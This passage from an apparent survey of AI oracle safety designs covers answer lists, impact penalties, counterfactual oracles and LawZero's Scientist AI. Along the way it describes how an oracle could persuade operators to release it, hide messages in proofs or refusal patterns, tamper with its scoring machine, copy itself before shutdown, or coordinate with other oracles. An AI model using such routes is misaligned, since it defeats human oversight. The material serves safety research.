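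Using only Bob's original preferences would prevent this, provided that he wasn't already a believer when the system learned them. If he was, the system would keep him a believer and pull him back if he ever began to have doubts. Original preferences can also lead people into lives that don't suit them. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life once he had it. An AI that follows his original preferences will encourage him to become a poet and then to remain one, even though he scores every round at −10.

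The paper compares eight possible standards:

| Whose judgement counts | Main problem |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment | Rewards making them easier to please |
| The person at the end | Ignores all earlier objections to the change |
| The person at the start | Can prevent growth or pursue an ambition they no longer have |
| The person they would have become without the AI | Gives up on doing better than that, and may still influence them |
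| The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | May permit little besides doing nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later rounds | Makes the AI less capable and allows influence that pays immediately |
| One version that the designers consider correct | Requires them to justify the choice, and may still lead the person away from it |
| Every version the person could become | May permit only doing nothing |

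Ignoring later rounds resembles a very short reset, and it has a drawback that Oberman's model doesn't include. A sensational headline may get a click today but make readers trust the site less tomorrow. A system that looks only one round ahead will choose that headline, while one that looks further ahead will avoid it. Planning further ahead therefore removes some bad influence but encourages other kinds, and no single planning length is safest for every system.

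The choice of standard also affects how to interpret the results on reliance. Oberman judges every loss by the person's original preferences. This standard may count it as a loss when advice changes someone for the better. It may also count advice as a success when it leads someone to pursue an old ambition that now makes them miserable.

The mathematics doesn't determine which changes are good. The numbers in Bob's example could also describe a student who hates difficult novels until a teacher makes her read one, and then wants to read nothing else. Most people would object to Bob's case and approve of the student's. Teachers and therapists are supposed to change people, so a rule against all influence would prevent an oracle from doing some of its most useful work.

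The last standard in the table is meant to allow such changes when nobody could reasonably object. The system may act only if every version of the person it could produce would rate the result at least as highly as having no system. The original Bob would object to seeing conspiracy theories, so the system has to do nothing. The rule is very strict. If the oracle could turn a patient into someone who distrusts medicine, that version of the patient could veto treatment for a broken leg.

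A practical version would have to exclude such remote possibilities, which means deciding whose objections count. It might then allow advice about the broken leg but stop an oracle from deciding whether someone should leave a marriage or change religion, since the person's later selves might disagree. The oracle could still supply facts and describe the options on those questions.

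## Limiting what the oracle may say and how much it may change

An oracle that can print any text will search all possible text, including lies and flattery, for a high score. Designers can narrow the search by fixing the permitted answers in advance, or penalise answers that would change the world a lot. Neither method requires them to write down everything people value, but both exclude some good advice.

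### A list of permitted answers

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is extremely intelligent and that at least one message would persuade people to release it, earning it the highest possible reward. The oracle will send that message if it can. A low-bandwidth oracle can't, because it has to choose from a list that people wrote without its help.

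In this design, people list answers they would be willing to act on regardless of why the oracle chooses them. The list includes a blank, which means the oracle gives no answer. The oracle picks an entry, and people act on it. Once they know the result, they give the oracle its reward and end the session. The reward covers only that answer, so the design is episodic.

For example, an investor could list 32 companies and ask which one's shares will do best over the next week. If the oracle's choice ranks r-th out of N, the reward is (N − r)/(N − 1), which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. People can also use their judgement to set the reward afterwards, without defining success in advance.

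Choosing one of n answers conveys at most log₂ n bits of information, which is 5 bits for a list of 32 and 10 for a list of 1,024. For more open-ended questions, Armstrong and O'Rourke suggest estimating the length of the shortest dangerous message and allowing only shorter ones. That estimate would be hard to make. In an alphabet of 32 symbols, "You will go blind" takes only 85 bits, and it would have most of the effect of the clinic's false warning. A list of answers that people have read is a better safeguard than a limit on length.

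If the clinic's list contains only the two honest recommendations and a blank, the oracle recommends the moderate treatment, and average health is 65 instead of the 70 that the lie would produce. The designers only had to leave out a message they could recognise as false, without defining honesty for a program. But the oracle can't suggest anything they failed to think of, such as a page describing both treatments.

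### When naming an answer makes it right

People read a low-bandwidth oracle's answer before the result is known, so the answer can affect the result. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are "top answer preserving", meaning that announcing the answer doesn't change which answer is best:

argmax over a in L of E[ R(a) | the screen is blank ] = argmax over a in L of E[ R(a) | the screen shows a ]

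Here L is the list and R(a) is the reward for answer a. The left side is the answer that would turn out best if the oracle stayed silent, and the right side is the answer that earns the most reward when people read it.

The question "Which of these 32 rivers will carry the most water in August?" meets the condition if nobody can do much about the rivers. The question "Will there be a run on this bank?" can fail it. The bank survives if the oracle stays silent, but a "yes" can cause the run it predicts, so either answer can earn the full reward. Neither word is dangerous to read, and the choice between them carries only one bit, but it decides whether the bank survives. Limiting the number of bits therefore limits how many answers the oracle can give, but not how much depends on them.

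Other questions meet the condition only if people react weakly. Suppose company A's shares would rise by 10% and company B's by 9%, and investors buy whichever company the oracle names. If their buying adds half a percentage point, B reaches only 9.5%, and A is the only answer that earns the full reward. If it adds two points, B reaches 11%, and either answer earns the full reward. The designers would need to know how strongly investors react before asking.

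### Answers that are safe only separately

Suppose designers are confident that any 5-bit message is safe, but they have a question with 1,024 possible answers. They might ask one oracle for the first five bits and another for the last five. They would then have approved 32 first halves and 32 second halves, but not the 1,024 combinations. A clinic that approves 32 medicines one at a time has a similar problem, because some of the 496 possible pairs may interact badly.

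The oracles may also have a reason to produce a bad combination. If nobody can judge the first half of a message until the second arrives, each oracle can supply half of one that persuades people to release them both. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose checking the first answer, rewarding it and shutting down that oracle before starting the next. The first oracle then gains nothing from what the second adds.

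This works for questions that split into parts whose answers can be checked separately. A water company looking for a leak in one of 1,024 pipes could first ask which of 32 districts it is in, confirm the answer with a meter, and then ask which of that district's 32 pipes is leaking. If a single oracle answers every question, each answer still needs its own reward, for much the same reason that short sessions remove the incentive to build reliance. If one reward covered 20 questions with 32 permitted answers each, the oracle could compose a 100-bit message across its answers.

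Rewarding each answer separately removes the motive to coordinate answers, but they can still combine harmfully by accident. For example, someone still has to check whether two recommended medicines are safe together.

### Adequate answers that a program can check

People can read only a short list. Simon Fischer's *How to safely use an optimizer* (2024) proposes a way to let an untrusted oracle search an enormous set of answers, if a program can check whether an answer is good enough. The oracle has to find an adequate answer instead of the best one, and there are usually far more adequate answers. Fischer assumes that only a tiny share of them also serve a hidden purpose of the oracle's.

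The designers choose a random formula that gives every possible answer a number from 1 to m, and they permit only the answers numbered 1. The oracle looks for an adequate answer among those, and a program checks both its quality and its number. If S is the number of adequate answers and D the number of dangerous ones among them, then

chance that any dangerous answer remains ≤ D/m

chance that no adequate answer remains ≤ m/S

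Suppose there are a trillion adequate answers, 1,000 of them dangerous, and m is 100 million. About 10,000 adequate answers remain, and the chance that any is dangerous is at most 1 in 100,000. The chance that no adequate answer remains is at most 1 in 10,000. If m is so large that only about one adequate answer remains, the method is close to quantilisation that makes every adequate answer equally likely, except that an untrusted oracle does the search.

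The oracle's choice still carries information. It can pick any answer left or refuse, which gives it about 13 bits if 10,000 answers are left and one bit if only one is. Even with one bit per question, a pattern of answers and refusals over 8,000 questions could carry a kilobyte. The delay before an answer could carry more, so the system should display its output at a fixed time.

Refusals are also dangerous because users who are told that the oracle found nothing may lower m and try again. In the example, reducing m to 100 would let about ten dangerous answers through, so an oracle whose objective favoured one of them could keep refusing until users lowered m that far. Fischer suggests comparing several different oracles, but notes that they might all adopt the same strategy.

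A critic of the proposal disputed the assumption that dangerous answers are rare. In the critic's example, a plan to cure cancer stores its results in an online database without a password, because a password has nothing to do with curing cancer. Strangers then copy the database, along with the oracle's own program. The critic argued that most adequate plans would have a fault like this unless someone worked to prevent it, so a randomly chosen plan probably would too. Fischer replied that ordinary security mistakes are easier to defend against than a superintelligent opponent, and that people should use the method only for goals that most adequate answers achieve safely. The method is therefore suited to avoiding dangers that are rare among adequate answers, such as a backdoor that exploits an obscure bug in one compiler.

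The critic added that a single bit might be enough for the oracle to choose the less secure of two respectable databases. Another commenter pointed out that an oracle with two answers left has to pick between two randomly selected plans, so it can't choose which bit to control. Both plans may well use the same database.

Mathematics is the clearest case in which a program can check the answer. Sarma and Hay (2017), in *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI*, recommend it as a subject for studying oracles, and note that engineers already use theorem provers to verify critical software and computer hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, go further, arguing that the only path to controllable advanced AI is to build systems that provably meet requirements set by people. A water company could precisely state the requirement that a pumping schedule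 never exceed a certain pressure, but not the requirement that a drought policy be fair.

Even a correct proof can carry a hidden message. In the discussion under *Contest*, Armstrong's 2019 competition for questions to ask an oracle, he remarked that he could easily hide one by adding unnecessary steps. Entrants suggested demanding the shortest proof, along with a proof that it is the shortest. People could also have a program read the proof and report only whether the theorem holds.

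### Subtracting points for change

An impact penalty leaves the oracle free to choose its message but makes large effects expensive. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give an AI the goal u − μR, where u measures success at its task, R measures its impact on the world, and μ sets the weight of the penalty. They put an upper limit on u so that a big enough success can't pay for any amount of impact. For an oracle, the formula becomes

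adjusted score of m = E[ V(F) | the screen shows m ] − μ × difference between the predicted worlds with m and with a blank

*Low impact agency* (2023) divides the problem into three parts: a default world for comparison, a measure of impact and a model to predict the effects. Armstrong and Levinstein's default is a world in which the AI never switches on. One of their measures uses billions of varied facts, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing prices on the Shanghai stock exchange, and takes the largest change in the probability of any combination of them. An AI that set out to take over the world's resources would change many of these facts, so a penalty based on this measure would discourage it even if its designers had never thought of its plan.

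The impact measure has to ignore effects that nobody could foresee. If an AI makes breakfast for an undecided voter, and the voter's mood then settles a very close election, the AI has changed history. Armstrong and Levinstein don't count this as high impact, because the breakfast didn't make either result predictably more likely.

A penalty can also rule out good advice. Suppose the oracle in the clinic example loses μ points for each percentage point of patients who behave differently than they would after a blank screen, when everyone does nothing.

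| Message | Average value | Patients who change | Score, μ = 0.3 | Score, μ = 0.5 | Score, μ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Take the strict treatment" | 44 | 30% | 35 | 29 | 17 |
| "Take the moderate treatment" | 65 | 90% | 38 | 20 | −16 |
| The false warning | 70 | 100% | 40 | 20 | −20 |
| Blank | 20 | 0% | 20 | 20 | 20 |

If μ is below about 0.37, the oracle issues the false warning. Between 0.37 and 0.8, it recommends the strict treatment, which does well because most patients ignore it. Above 0.8, it prints nothing. No value of μ makes it recommend the moderate treatment, the honest recommendation that does the most good.

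Armstrong and Levinstein warn that if designers look for the right μ by starting with a very high value and lowering it until the AI does something useful, one small step could take the AI from doing nothing to doing something dangerous. They also doubt that a safe value always exists, because even the news that an AI had done something might affect economic policy and the future of AI research.

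The penalty treats improvements and harms alike. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) observes that research on side effects generally uses the default world to measure how much has changed, not to judge how well the AI has done. Counting only harmful changes would avoid this problem, but someone would have to list the harms. The penalty also depends on what would otherwise have happened. If patients who saw a blank screen went to a doctor who recommended the moderate treatment, the oracle would incur almost no penalty for giving the same advice.

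Armstrong and Levinstein discuss several ways to allow useful effects. The simplest is to exempt the AI's message by comparing a world where the AI produced it with one where a random process happened to produce the same words. This discourages the AI from acting by other means, but it does little for an oracle that can act only through its message. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous.

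Another option is to exempt a particular success from the penalty for changing the world. Suppose an AI recommends one of 1,000 stocks, and its owners will announce that the advice was good if that stock does best. The penalty compares the world where the AI's advice succeeded with one where a random pick succeeded, which would happen one time in 1,000. The AI can then make success much more likely than chance without being penalised for it, but it loses points for any further difference between those worlds.

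Armstrong and Levinstein's most unusual proposal uses two AIs to aim a laser at an approaching asteroid. One calculates the horizontal coordinate and the other the vertical, and each considers only worlds in which the other is switched off. Giving the correct coordinate has almost no impact in those worlds because the laser misses anyway. Since both AIs are actually on, the laser hits. The plan depends on two low impacts adding up to a large one, which is also a danger when many such AIs work at once. Making each AI indifferent to the others' output would remove this danger, but Armstrong and Levinstein call this a patch and don't claim that it solves the general problem.

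### Facts, forecasts for several options, or one recommendation

Designers can also restrict the kind of answer an oracle gives. For the clinic, the choices look like this:

| Kind of answer | What the patient reads | Who decides what is best | How the oracle could still steer the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | How likely a certain side effect is | The patient | By choosing among self-fulfilling forecasts, or by withholding an answer |
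| Options with forecasts | Both treatments, with the likely results of each | The patient | By giving a false forecast for an option that nobody will then test |
| One recommendation | "Take the moderate treatment" | The value function | By choosing whichever permitted recommendation scores best |

A single recommendation from a list of 32 carries 5 bits, whereas ten probabilities rounded to the nearest percentage point carry about 67. The single recommendation therefore has less room for a hidden message, but it also leaves the patient less to decide. Cheng and colleagues describe two ways to make language models give fewer verdicts. A prompt can instruct the model to identify the user's goal before it replies, or developers can train the model to leave the judgement to the user more often.

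*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system that only gives probabilities for statements. Its training data separate facts from claims that somebody made, so that it learns what is true instead of what people say. The effects of its answers never count towards its training reward. Before releasing an answer, the system compares the predicted chance of a specified harm if it answers with the chance if it stays silent. It withholds the answer if answering would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a threshold. For example, a threshold of 0.5 lets the odds of harm rise by up to 65%, so the system would release an answer that raised the risk from 1% to 1.5%, but not one that raised it to 2%.

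This filter compares an answer with a blank one, as an impact penalty does, but counts only harm. It would therefore allow the advice to take the moderate treatment, which a general penalty blocks. But people have to specify the harms, and the system has to predict them correctly. Bengio and colleagues prove that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, under assumptions about the training process and about how rare such predictors are. They set out requirements for preparing the data but give no finished method, and the proof doesn't cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse.

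A system that reports only probabilities must still choose between forecasts when several would be self-fulfilling. Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, imagines a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed. Investors will read the answer, and either 10% or 90% would become correct if announced, so by picking a figure the oracle would make a decision about her company that she never asked it to make.

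Heitzig's solution is for the oracle to report a range set by a fixed rule. For simple questions, if people react steadily enough, one end of the range is the chance of the event with no forecast, and the other is the forecast people would reach by asking repeatedly until the answer stopped changing. For the fund-raising appeal whose only fixed point is 70%, the oracle would report 60% to 70% if the chance with no forecast were 60%. When the answer has no effect on the event, the range shrinks to a single number. Heitzig also gives a version that includes every self-fulfilling forecast. This leaves the oracle no choice about what to report, but the founder would receive a range covering at least 10% to 90%, which tells her very little.

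### A contest for useful questions

Armstrong's 2019 contest offered $1,000 for questions that would get useful work out of a restricted oracle. Part of the money was for low-bandwidth oracles and part for oracles that learn only when their answers are erased. Entrants had to say how long each session would last and how people would calculate the reward by the end of it. That excluded questions such as why nobody has found alien life, which might go unanswered for centuries.

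According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, published in June 2020, two people shared the low-bandwidth prize. William_S proposed having the oracle choose from a list of possible criticisms of a plan for building a safe AI. Researchers would spend equal time on the oracle's choice and on a random one, then reward the oracle if its choice proved more useful. Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle where to find evidence of the most serious crime in progress, and entered several similar ideas. Most entries didn't fix the size of the list, so the sizes below are only examples.

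| Entry | Permitted answers | What earns the reward | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticise a plan | 32 possible criticisms | Being more useful than a random criticism | 5 bits |
| Find a software bug | 1 million lines of code, 4 kinds of bug | The seriousness of the bug | 22 bits |
| Find a crime | 10 kinds of place in every 100-metre square of land on Earth | The seriousness of the crime | 37 bits |
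| Plan an evacuation | Any combination of 100 neighbourhoods | The actual costs and benefits | 100 bits |

The evacuation entry hardly counts as low-bandwidth, although every permitted answer is a set of places. A bad answer could also do serious harm, by emptying the wrong neighbourhoods or leaving people in the path of a flood. If the oracle names the wrong line of code, some experts lose only an afternoon's work. The potential harm from the crime entry is somewhere in between. Wei Dai described it as a way to run a "minimally intrusive police state", and restricting the oracle to a short list of answers does not limit what the police do with them.

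In "Consequentialist", another of Wei Dai's entries, people list several courses of action, follow the one the oracle picks, and later reward the oracle according to how good the results were. This is Karnofsky's loop, except that the oracle chooses from a short list instead of searching widely. A commenter, cousin_it, pointed out that it could fail if a hostile AI were close to gaining power and one of the listed actions would stop it. If the hostile AI would give the oracle the maximum reward, the oracle does best by recommending a different action.

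The most useful entries have the oracle tell people where to look and leave them to judge what they find, so these entries work only as well as that judgement. One entrant wanted the oracle to pick out the paragraph of a research proposal most worth studying, but conceded that it would select for apparent rather than real insight. Armstrong agreed that this would remain a problem until people could measure real insight. Knowing which item the oracle picked can also bias the judges, so in Wei Dai's proposal for finding overlooked comments on a website, they score the oracle's choice alongside several random comments without knowing which is which.

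## Making the oracle ignore the effect of its answer

Designers can let an oracle print anything, instead of limiting it to a short list of answers, and make sure that its reward never depends on how people react. Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle, for example, earns a reward only for answers that nobody reads.

### Rewarding answers that nobody reads

The operators ask the oracle for a quantity F that somebody can measure later, such as a company's profit next year. The oracle stores its answer, o, where nobody can see it, and a random device decides what happens next. In, say, 99 cases out of 100, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down and only then read the answer. In the remaining case, called an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer, and a program waits until F is known, compares it with o and gives the oracle a reward S(F, o).

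The oracle's reward is already fixed at zero by the time anybody reads its answer, so it would gain no reward by persuading the operators to release it.

With E standing for an erasure,

expected reward = P(E) × E[ S(F, o) | E ] + (1 − P(E)) × 0

The random device sets P(E), so the answer can raise the reward only through E[ S(F, o) | E ]. If the score is the negative of the squared error, this equals

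−(o − E(F | E))² − variance of F given E

In the fund-raising example, announcing a number changed both the chance of success and how unpredictable the result was. During an erasure nobody has seen the number, so o can't change either E(F | E) or the variance. The oracle can only close the gap in the first term, which it does by reporting

o = E(F | E)

This is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer. The argument fails if the oracle can influence the random device, because squared error is always a penalty and the oracle would gain by preventing erasures.

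Operators can get answers as long as they like by asking many questions at once and adding up the scores, or by having the oracle pick an item and state its probability. Suppose a doctor asks which disease a patient will turn out to have. The oracle names a disease and gives it probability o. If the answer is erased, the oracle scores 2o − o² when the disease is right and −o² when it is wrong. If the disease's true probability is p, the average score after an erasure is 2op − o², which reaches its maximum of p² at o = p. A disease with a 50% chance can score at most 0.25 on average and one with a 30% chance only 0.09, so the oracle names the more likely disease and reports its true probability.

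The alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked whether the design needs a reward function. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, answered that a program that predicts the next item in a series of observations would also work. The operators add a marker for "erasure" to the history, and the program predicts what usually follows such a history. They can also compare this forecast with one made without the marker to see how far publication could change the result. But the forecast without the marker takes its own publication into account, so the comparison requires running the kind of forecaster that erasure was meant to replace.

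### Twenty-six companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the idea on 26 fictional companies. If nobody reads the forecast, the first company makes a profit of 25, the second 24, and so on down to 0. If people read it, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. They trained a small neural network to predict each company's profit, using only the occasions when the forecast was erased.

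The company would earn 6 without a published forecast. Publishing a forecast of x changes its profit to 0.7 × 6 + 0.6x, or 4.2 + 0.6x.

| Published forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 7.8 | 8.88 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

The trained oracle reports 6, and the company makes a profit of 7.8. A corrected forecast of 7.8 would also be wrong, because the higher forecast raises the profit again. The only forecast that would prove correct is the fixed point, where x = 4.2 + 0.6x, so x = 4.2/0.4 = 10.5.

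In the experiment, the network's error fell to zero when its forecasts were erased, but not when they were published. A perfect counterfactual oracle's published forecasts would be wrong by 30% of the profit each company would have made without publication, so the average squared error across the 26 companies would be about 19. More training can't reduce this error, because the network is trained to predict what profits would be if its forecasts weren't published.

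Publishing an honest forecast multiplies every company's profit by 1.3 and leaves their order unchanged, so an investor who wants to know only which company will do best is unaffected. An investor who keeps the forecast secret and trades too little to move the market gets a nearly correct profit figure.

### Recommendations that fail once people read them

The same gap makes the oracle's advice wrong in the example of the two roads across the city. On erased mornings everyone takes the main road, so the oracle correctly forecasts 10 minutes for the side road and 20 for the main one. When 1,000 drivers read this and switch, the side road takes 30 minutes. An ordinary forecaster would at least learn from the traffic jam, but the counterfactual oracle will make the same forecast the next day because it learns only from erased mornings, when the side road is empty.

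In the clinic, the result depends on what the staff do during an erasure. If they run a trial in which every patient completes the assigned treatment, the oracle learns values of 100 for the strict treatment and 70 for the moderate one. The clinic then recommends the strict treatment, which most patients refuse. If the staff instead offer each treatment in the usual way and record every patient's outcome, the forecasts are 44 for offering the strict treatment and 65 for offering the moderate one. The clinic can then choose correctly if patients respond the same way to an ordinary offer as to one they know an oracle supports.

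Forecasts that ignore their own effect are best used as warnings, because people who ask about a danger usually hope to prevent it. If the oracle forecasts 300 deaths from a flood and the town evacuates in response, the forecast was useful even though nobody dies.

### What the operators have to guarantee

The question "will this treatment work?" gets a useful answer only if the staff test the treatment whenever an erasure occurs. A clinic that asks about 300 treatments, with one erasure in 100, should expect to test about three. It can't predict which ones, so it must be willing to test any of the 300. This requirement excludes most questions about wars or national economies. The clinic also can't ask the oracle to name the best treatment and have a machine give it to a patient without anyone reading the answer, because the answer would then affect the patient even during an erasure.

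The scoring program has to measure the result without being open to manipulation. That is fairly easy for a share price, which the program can copy from a source chosen beforehand. It is much harder for a patient's quality of life, which somebody usually has to judge.

When an oracle's answer is erased, its operators will want to ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke warn them not to ask a second oracle the same question. The first oracle may predict that they will, and its best forecast then describes a world in which people read the second oracle's answer instead of one in which they read neither answer.

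Finally, the oracle has to be episodic. Otherwise it could use the answers that people do read to get easier questions or a more favourable scoring system later.

### Turner's objection to the scoring machine

Turner thought this design only moved the problem of manipulation from people to the scoring machine. The design assumes that a superintelligence cannot manipulate that machine, but the highest-scoring output might be one that alters it so that it always records a match. People couldn't check for this, because the design forbids them to look at the output. A capable enough oracle might also copy itself elsewhere before the operators shut it down. Turner wanted proposals to remove the cause of manipulation, so that safety wouldn't depend on engineers blocking every exploit a powerful search might find.

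A defender replied that the design does address a cause of manipulation. An oracle gains from manipulation when its reward depends on how its output has affected the world or a human judge. Here the correct answer comes from events that the output didn't affect, and the scoring program only subtracts one number from another, which offers far fewer opportunities for manipulation than a person does. On the worry about copying, the defender replied that an oracle with no stake in later answers gains nothing from surviving, but agreed that such an oracle may be hard to build. Turner found the reasoning useful but was not convinced that it succeeded.

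Other critics doubted that the oracle would learn well. It scores zero for every published answer, however accurate. If it counts those zeros as feedback, accuracy makes no difference to its score in 99 of every 100 training examples. Engineers can avoid this by training it only on unpublished answers, but it then needs 100,000 questions to get 1,000 training examples.

Erasure takes more effort than training the oracle on past records and then stopping, but it gives a better test of the oracle's current accuracy. The random device acts after the oracle has answered, so the scored questions are a random sample of current ones. The oracle's accuracy on them therefore shows how well it would do on the rest if nobody read those answers either. Accuracy on old records does not show this when conditions change.

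### When erased answers leak back

Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein (2023), in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, argue that erasing an answer may not hide it as well as it seems to. Operators want answers to all their questions, so if an answer is erased, they will probably rephrase the question and ask again. If the oracle gives a similar answer and people read it, the program scores the erased answer against a world that the oracle has influenced, and the reward again favours fixed points.

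Several companies with separate oracles would have the same problem. Hudson and Treutlein imagine OpenAI and DeepMind each asking a counterfactual oracle about the price of semiconductors. Each oracle forecasts as if nobody will read its own answer but people will read the other's. In the example of the company that would earn 6, if investors react to whichever forecast they can see, the first oracle reports 4.2 plus 0.6 times the second's forecast, and the second does the same with the first's. The only pair of forecasts that satisfies both equations is 10.5 and 10.5, the fixed point that the erasures were supposed to avoid.

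Changing the imagined world doesn't easily solve this. If the oracle predicts a world in which it doesn't exist, people there might build another oracle and ask it the same question. If it predicts a world in which nobody can build an oracle, the forecast may still contain useful research, but it would be a poor guide to real-world AI policy. Nobody knows how to train an oracle to predict such a world either, because engineers can't make that world occur even one time in 100.

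A more practical suggestion is for the oracle to predict what would happen if people read a simple program's forecast instead of its own. If that program always outputs 5, the oracle reports 4.2 + 0.6 × 5 = 7.2. Publishing 7.2 leads to a profit of 8.52, so the forecast is 1.32 too low, compared with 1.8 for the original design. The oracle doesn't have to search for a fixed point, but somebody has to choose the simple program.

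Hudson and Treutlein also distinguish an oracle that predicts an imaginary world from one that is "consequence-blind", which ignores any effect of its predictions. Someone asked whether Harry Potter could beat Superman knows that the fight is imaginary, but may still choose an answer to impress friends. Similarly, an oracle could describe a world in which it gave no answer, but still choose the description for its effect on real readers.

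Under erasure rewards, an oracle gains nothing within a single episode from the effect of its answer, but this doesn't prove that training has produced an oracle without longer-term aims. One oracle might maximise its total accuracy over all future questions, which would favour attracting many easy ones. Another might minimise its total error, which would favour being asked as little as possible. Both could score as well in training as an oracle that considers one question at a time, if they can't influence later questions during training. Two similar oracles might also help each other without communicating, if each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose.

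Training may favour a program that honestly reports its probability estimates, because such a program is simpler. Every accurate forecaster has to estimate probabilities, and reporting them takes less calculation than working out which report would score best after people react. Hudson and Treutlein nevertheless thought that an oracle that ignores all its effects was unlikely to arise by default, and they knew of no training method that would make it more likely.

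### Putting the blank screen inside the model

Holtman (2021), in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, removes the need to erase real answers. The oracle learns from past records how the world changes, then uses this knowledge to build a "planning world", a deliberately inaccurate simulation in which people always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that best describes the simulated future:

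answer = argmax over o of E[ quality of o as a description of F | the screen is blank ]

The oracle then displays this answer in the real world, so operators get an answer every time without waiting for a random device.

This requires the learning system to predict the effect of a blank screen without ever having seen one. The company example shows how that can go wrong. Suppose the records contain published forecasts of 6, 8 and 10, which led to profits of 7.8, 9 and 10.2. These points lie on a straight line. If the system treats a blank screen as a forecast of zero and extends the line, it predicts a profit of 4.2. The correct answer is 6, because publishing a forecast of zero discourages investors and publishing nothing does not.

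Holtman suggests using cases in which people received an answer to an unrelated question, since they learned no more about the company than they would have from a blank screen. This works if the oracle has given no answer about enough similar companies, for reasons unconnected with their prospects. Random erasures provide the missing evidence directly, and Holtman treats them as a form of experiment that the learning system can use. A sensible compromise would be to erase a few real answers and use those cases to check the simulated blank screen.

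The design has the same weakness as the original if people who see a blank screen ask another oracle. It also does not reduce ordinary errors in the learned model.

### An oracle with no concept of itself

Byrnes (2019), in *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle*, proposed building an oracle that doesn't know about itself. The program would learn to fill in missing parts of a huge body of data, such as the internet, without marking any part of its world model as "me". It might learn from the news that a famous AI runs on a supercomputer in Mexico and still not represent that AI as itself. A program that doesn't connect its output with anything in the world can't plan to use that output.

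Such a program can't interpret a question as addressed to it, so the operators would search its model with ordinary software. To find a cancer treatment, they would search for the most likely scenario in which somebody discovers a cure within ten years. The search might return a scenario in which a university scientist combines two existing therapies, and the operators could then try the combination themselves.

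Karnofsky's loop looks for the highest-scoring plan, but this search looks for a likely route to a cure, which keeps it closer to what people might ordinarily do. It can still leave out something important, as in Byrnes's example of a scenario in which "cancer is cured" because a plague kills everyone. He would have operators reject extremely improbable scenarios and ask follow-up questions about side effects, expecting answers that might be wrong but would not be manipulative.

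Once newspapers report that the oracle has cured cancer, people may be most likely to find a cure for Alzheimer's disease by asking the same oracle. The oracle then has to predict its own answer. To avoid this, Byrnes suggests asking for a discovery by a group with no access to AI oracles.

The main objection, from a commenter, was that such an oracle would probably be safe but nobody knew how to build one. Training rewards good predictions, and a program that affects the world can often predict better if it takes its own effect into account. Two of Byrnes's three examples, a large language model and an algorithm modelled on the human brain, seemed likely to develop self-knowledge. Byrnes withdrew a claim about the third, an idealised method of prediction, and described the proposal as brainstorming. Hudson and Treutlein agree that an unaware oracle would be preferable to one that predicts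 an imaginary world. They add that removing every clue might be impossible, because a program could infer its own existence from a fact as simple as "machines can make predictions".

### Scientist AI

The largest current project of this kind is Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others proposed in 2025. Bengio founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal that year to develop it. The core of Scientist AI is the predictor described earlier, which gives only probabilities and is meant to have no preference about what happens.

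LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* explains that a contested claim enters the training data only as a record of who made it, where and when. The truth of the claim becomes a hidden variable that helps to explain the records, so the predictor has to estimate its probability.

Suppose a bridge is equally likely to be open or closed, and each of three websites has an 80% chance of reporting a closure if the bridge is closed and a 10% chance if it is open. If all three report a closure independently, the odds that the bridge is closed are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 to 1. If two of the sites copied the third, the odds are only 8 to 1. The predictor is supposed to learn how likely the bridge is to be closed, but a program trained to imitate websites learns how likely the next website is to report a closure.

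In general, the training target is the probability that follows from a broad set of starting assumptions and a fixed body of data. The penalty is zero only when the predictor matches this target on every question. Bengio and colleagues also forbid engineers from choosing between saved versions of the predictor based on the effects of published answers. If an answer changes the world, the result can enter later training data as an ordinary observation, but nobody may reward a predictor for causing it.

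They call this property consequence-invariance and give it a mathematical form. If two futures are mirror images that the starting assumptions treat alike, swapping them must leave the predictor's answers unchanged. In their example, a number z moves up or down by one at each step, and any published chance of an upward move between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A forecaster could steer z towards 5 by announcing 75% whenever z was below 5 and 25% whenever it was above, and every forecast would be correct. The symmetry forbids this, because it requires

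forecast of "up" at z = 1 − forecast of "up" at −z

The forecast at z = 0 must therefore be 50%, which rules out steering z towards 5, since that needs a forecast of 75%. But the rule permits a forecaster that steers z towards 0, because that policy is its own mirror image. Consequence-invariance thus rules out some preferences about the future but not all. Bengio and colleagues require the training process, rather than every predictor, to have this symmetry, because a predictor will almost certainly lack it when training starts and can break it later by making uneven errors. They acknowledge that this requirement is difficult to test from a system's behaviour.

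Unlike the erasure oracle, Scientist AI should publish a forecast that remains correct after people have read it:

q = Q(F | the system publishes q)

where Q is the predictor's estimate. For the company in the experiment, it would publish 10.5 instead of 6. When several forecasts would be correct, ordinary program code outside the predictor chooses between them by written rules that people can audit. For the bank with three correct forecasts, a rule that preferred less harm would publish a 10% chance of a run.

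This makes the choice visible, but somebody still has to decide what counts as harm. Sometimes no forecast is correct once published, as with the intensive-care patients whose forecast determines whether they get extra care. The code may then publish the forecast with the smallest error, which is again the 70% that leaves them without it. A filter that compares publishing with silence might not block this, because the patients wouldn't get extra care under silence either.

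### What LawZero has proved and built

The main theorem limits the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one whose published answers would raise the risk of a specified harm too far. Sort all possible predictors into bands with similar training penalties. Let r be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, and let c be the most that training can multiply that share in any band. Then

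chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ c × r

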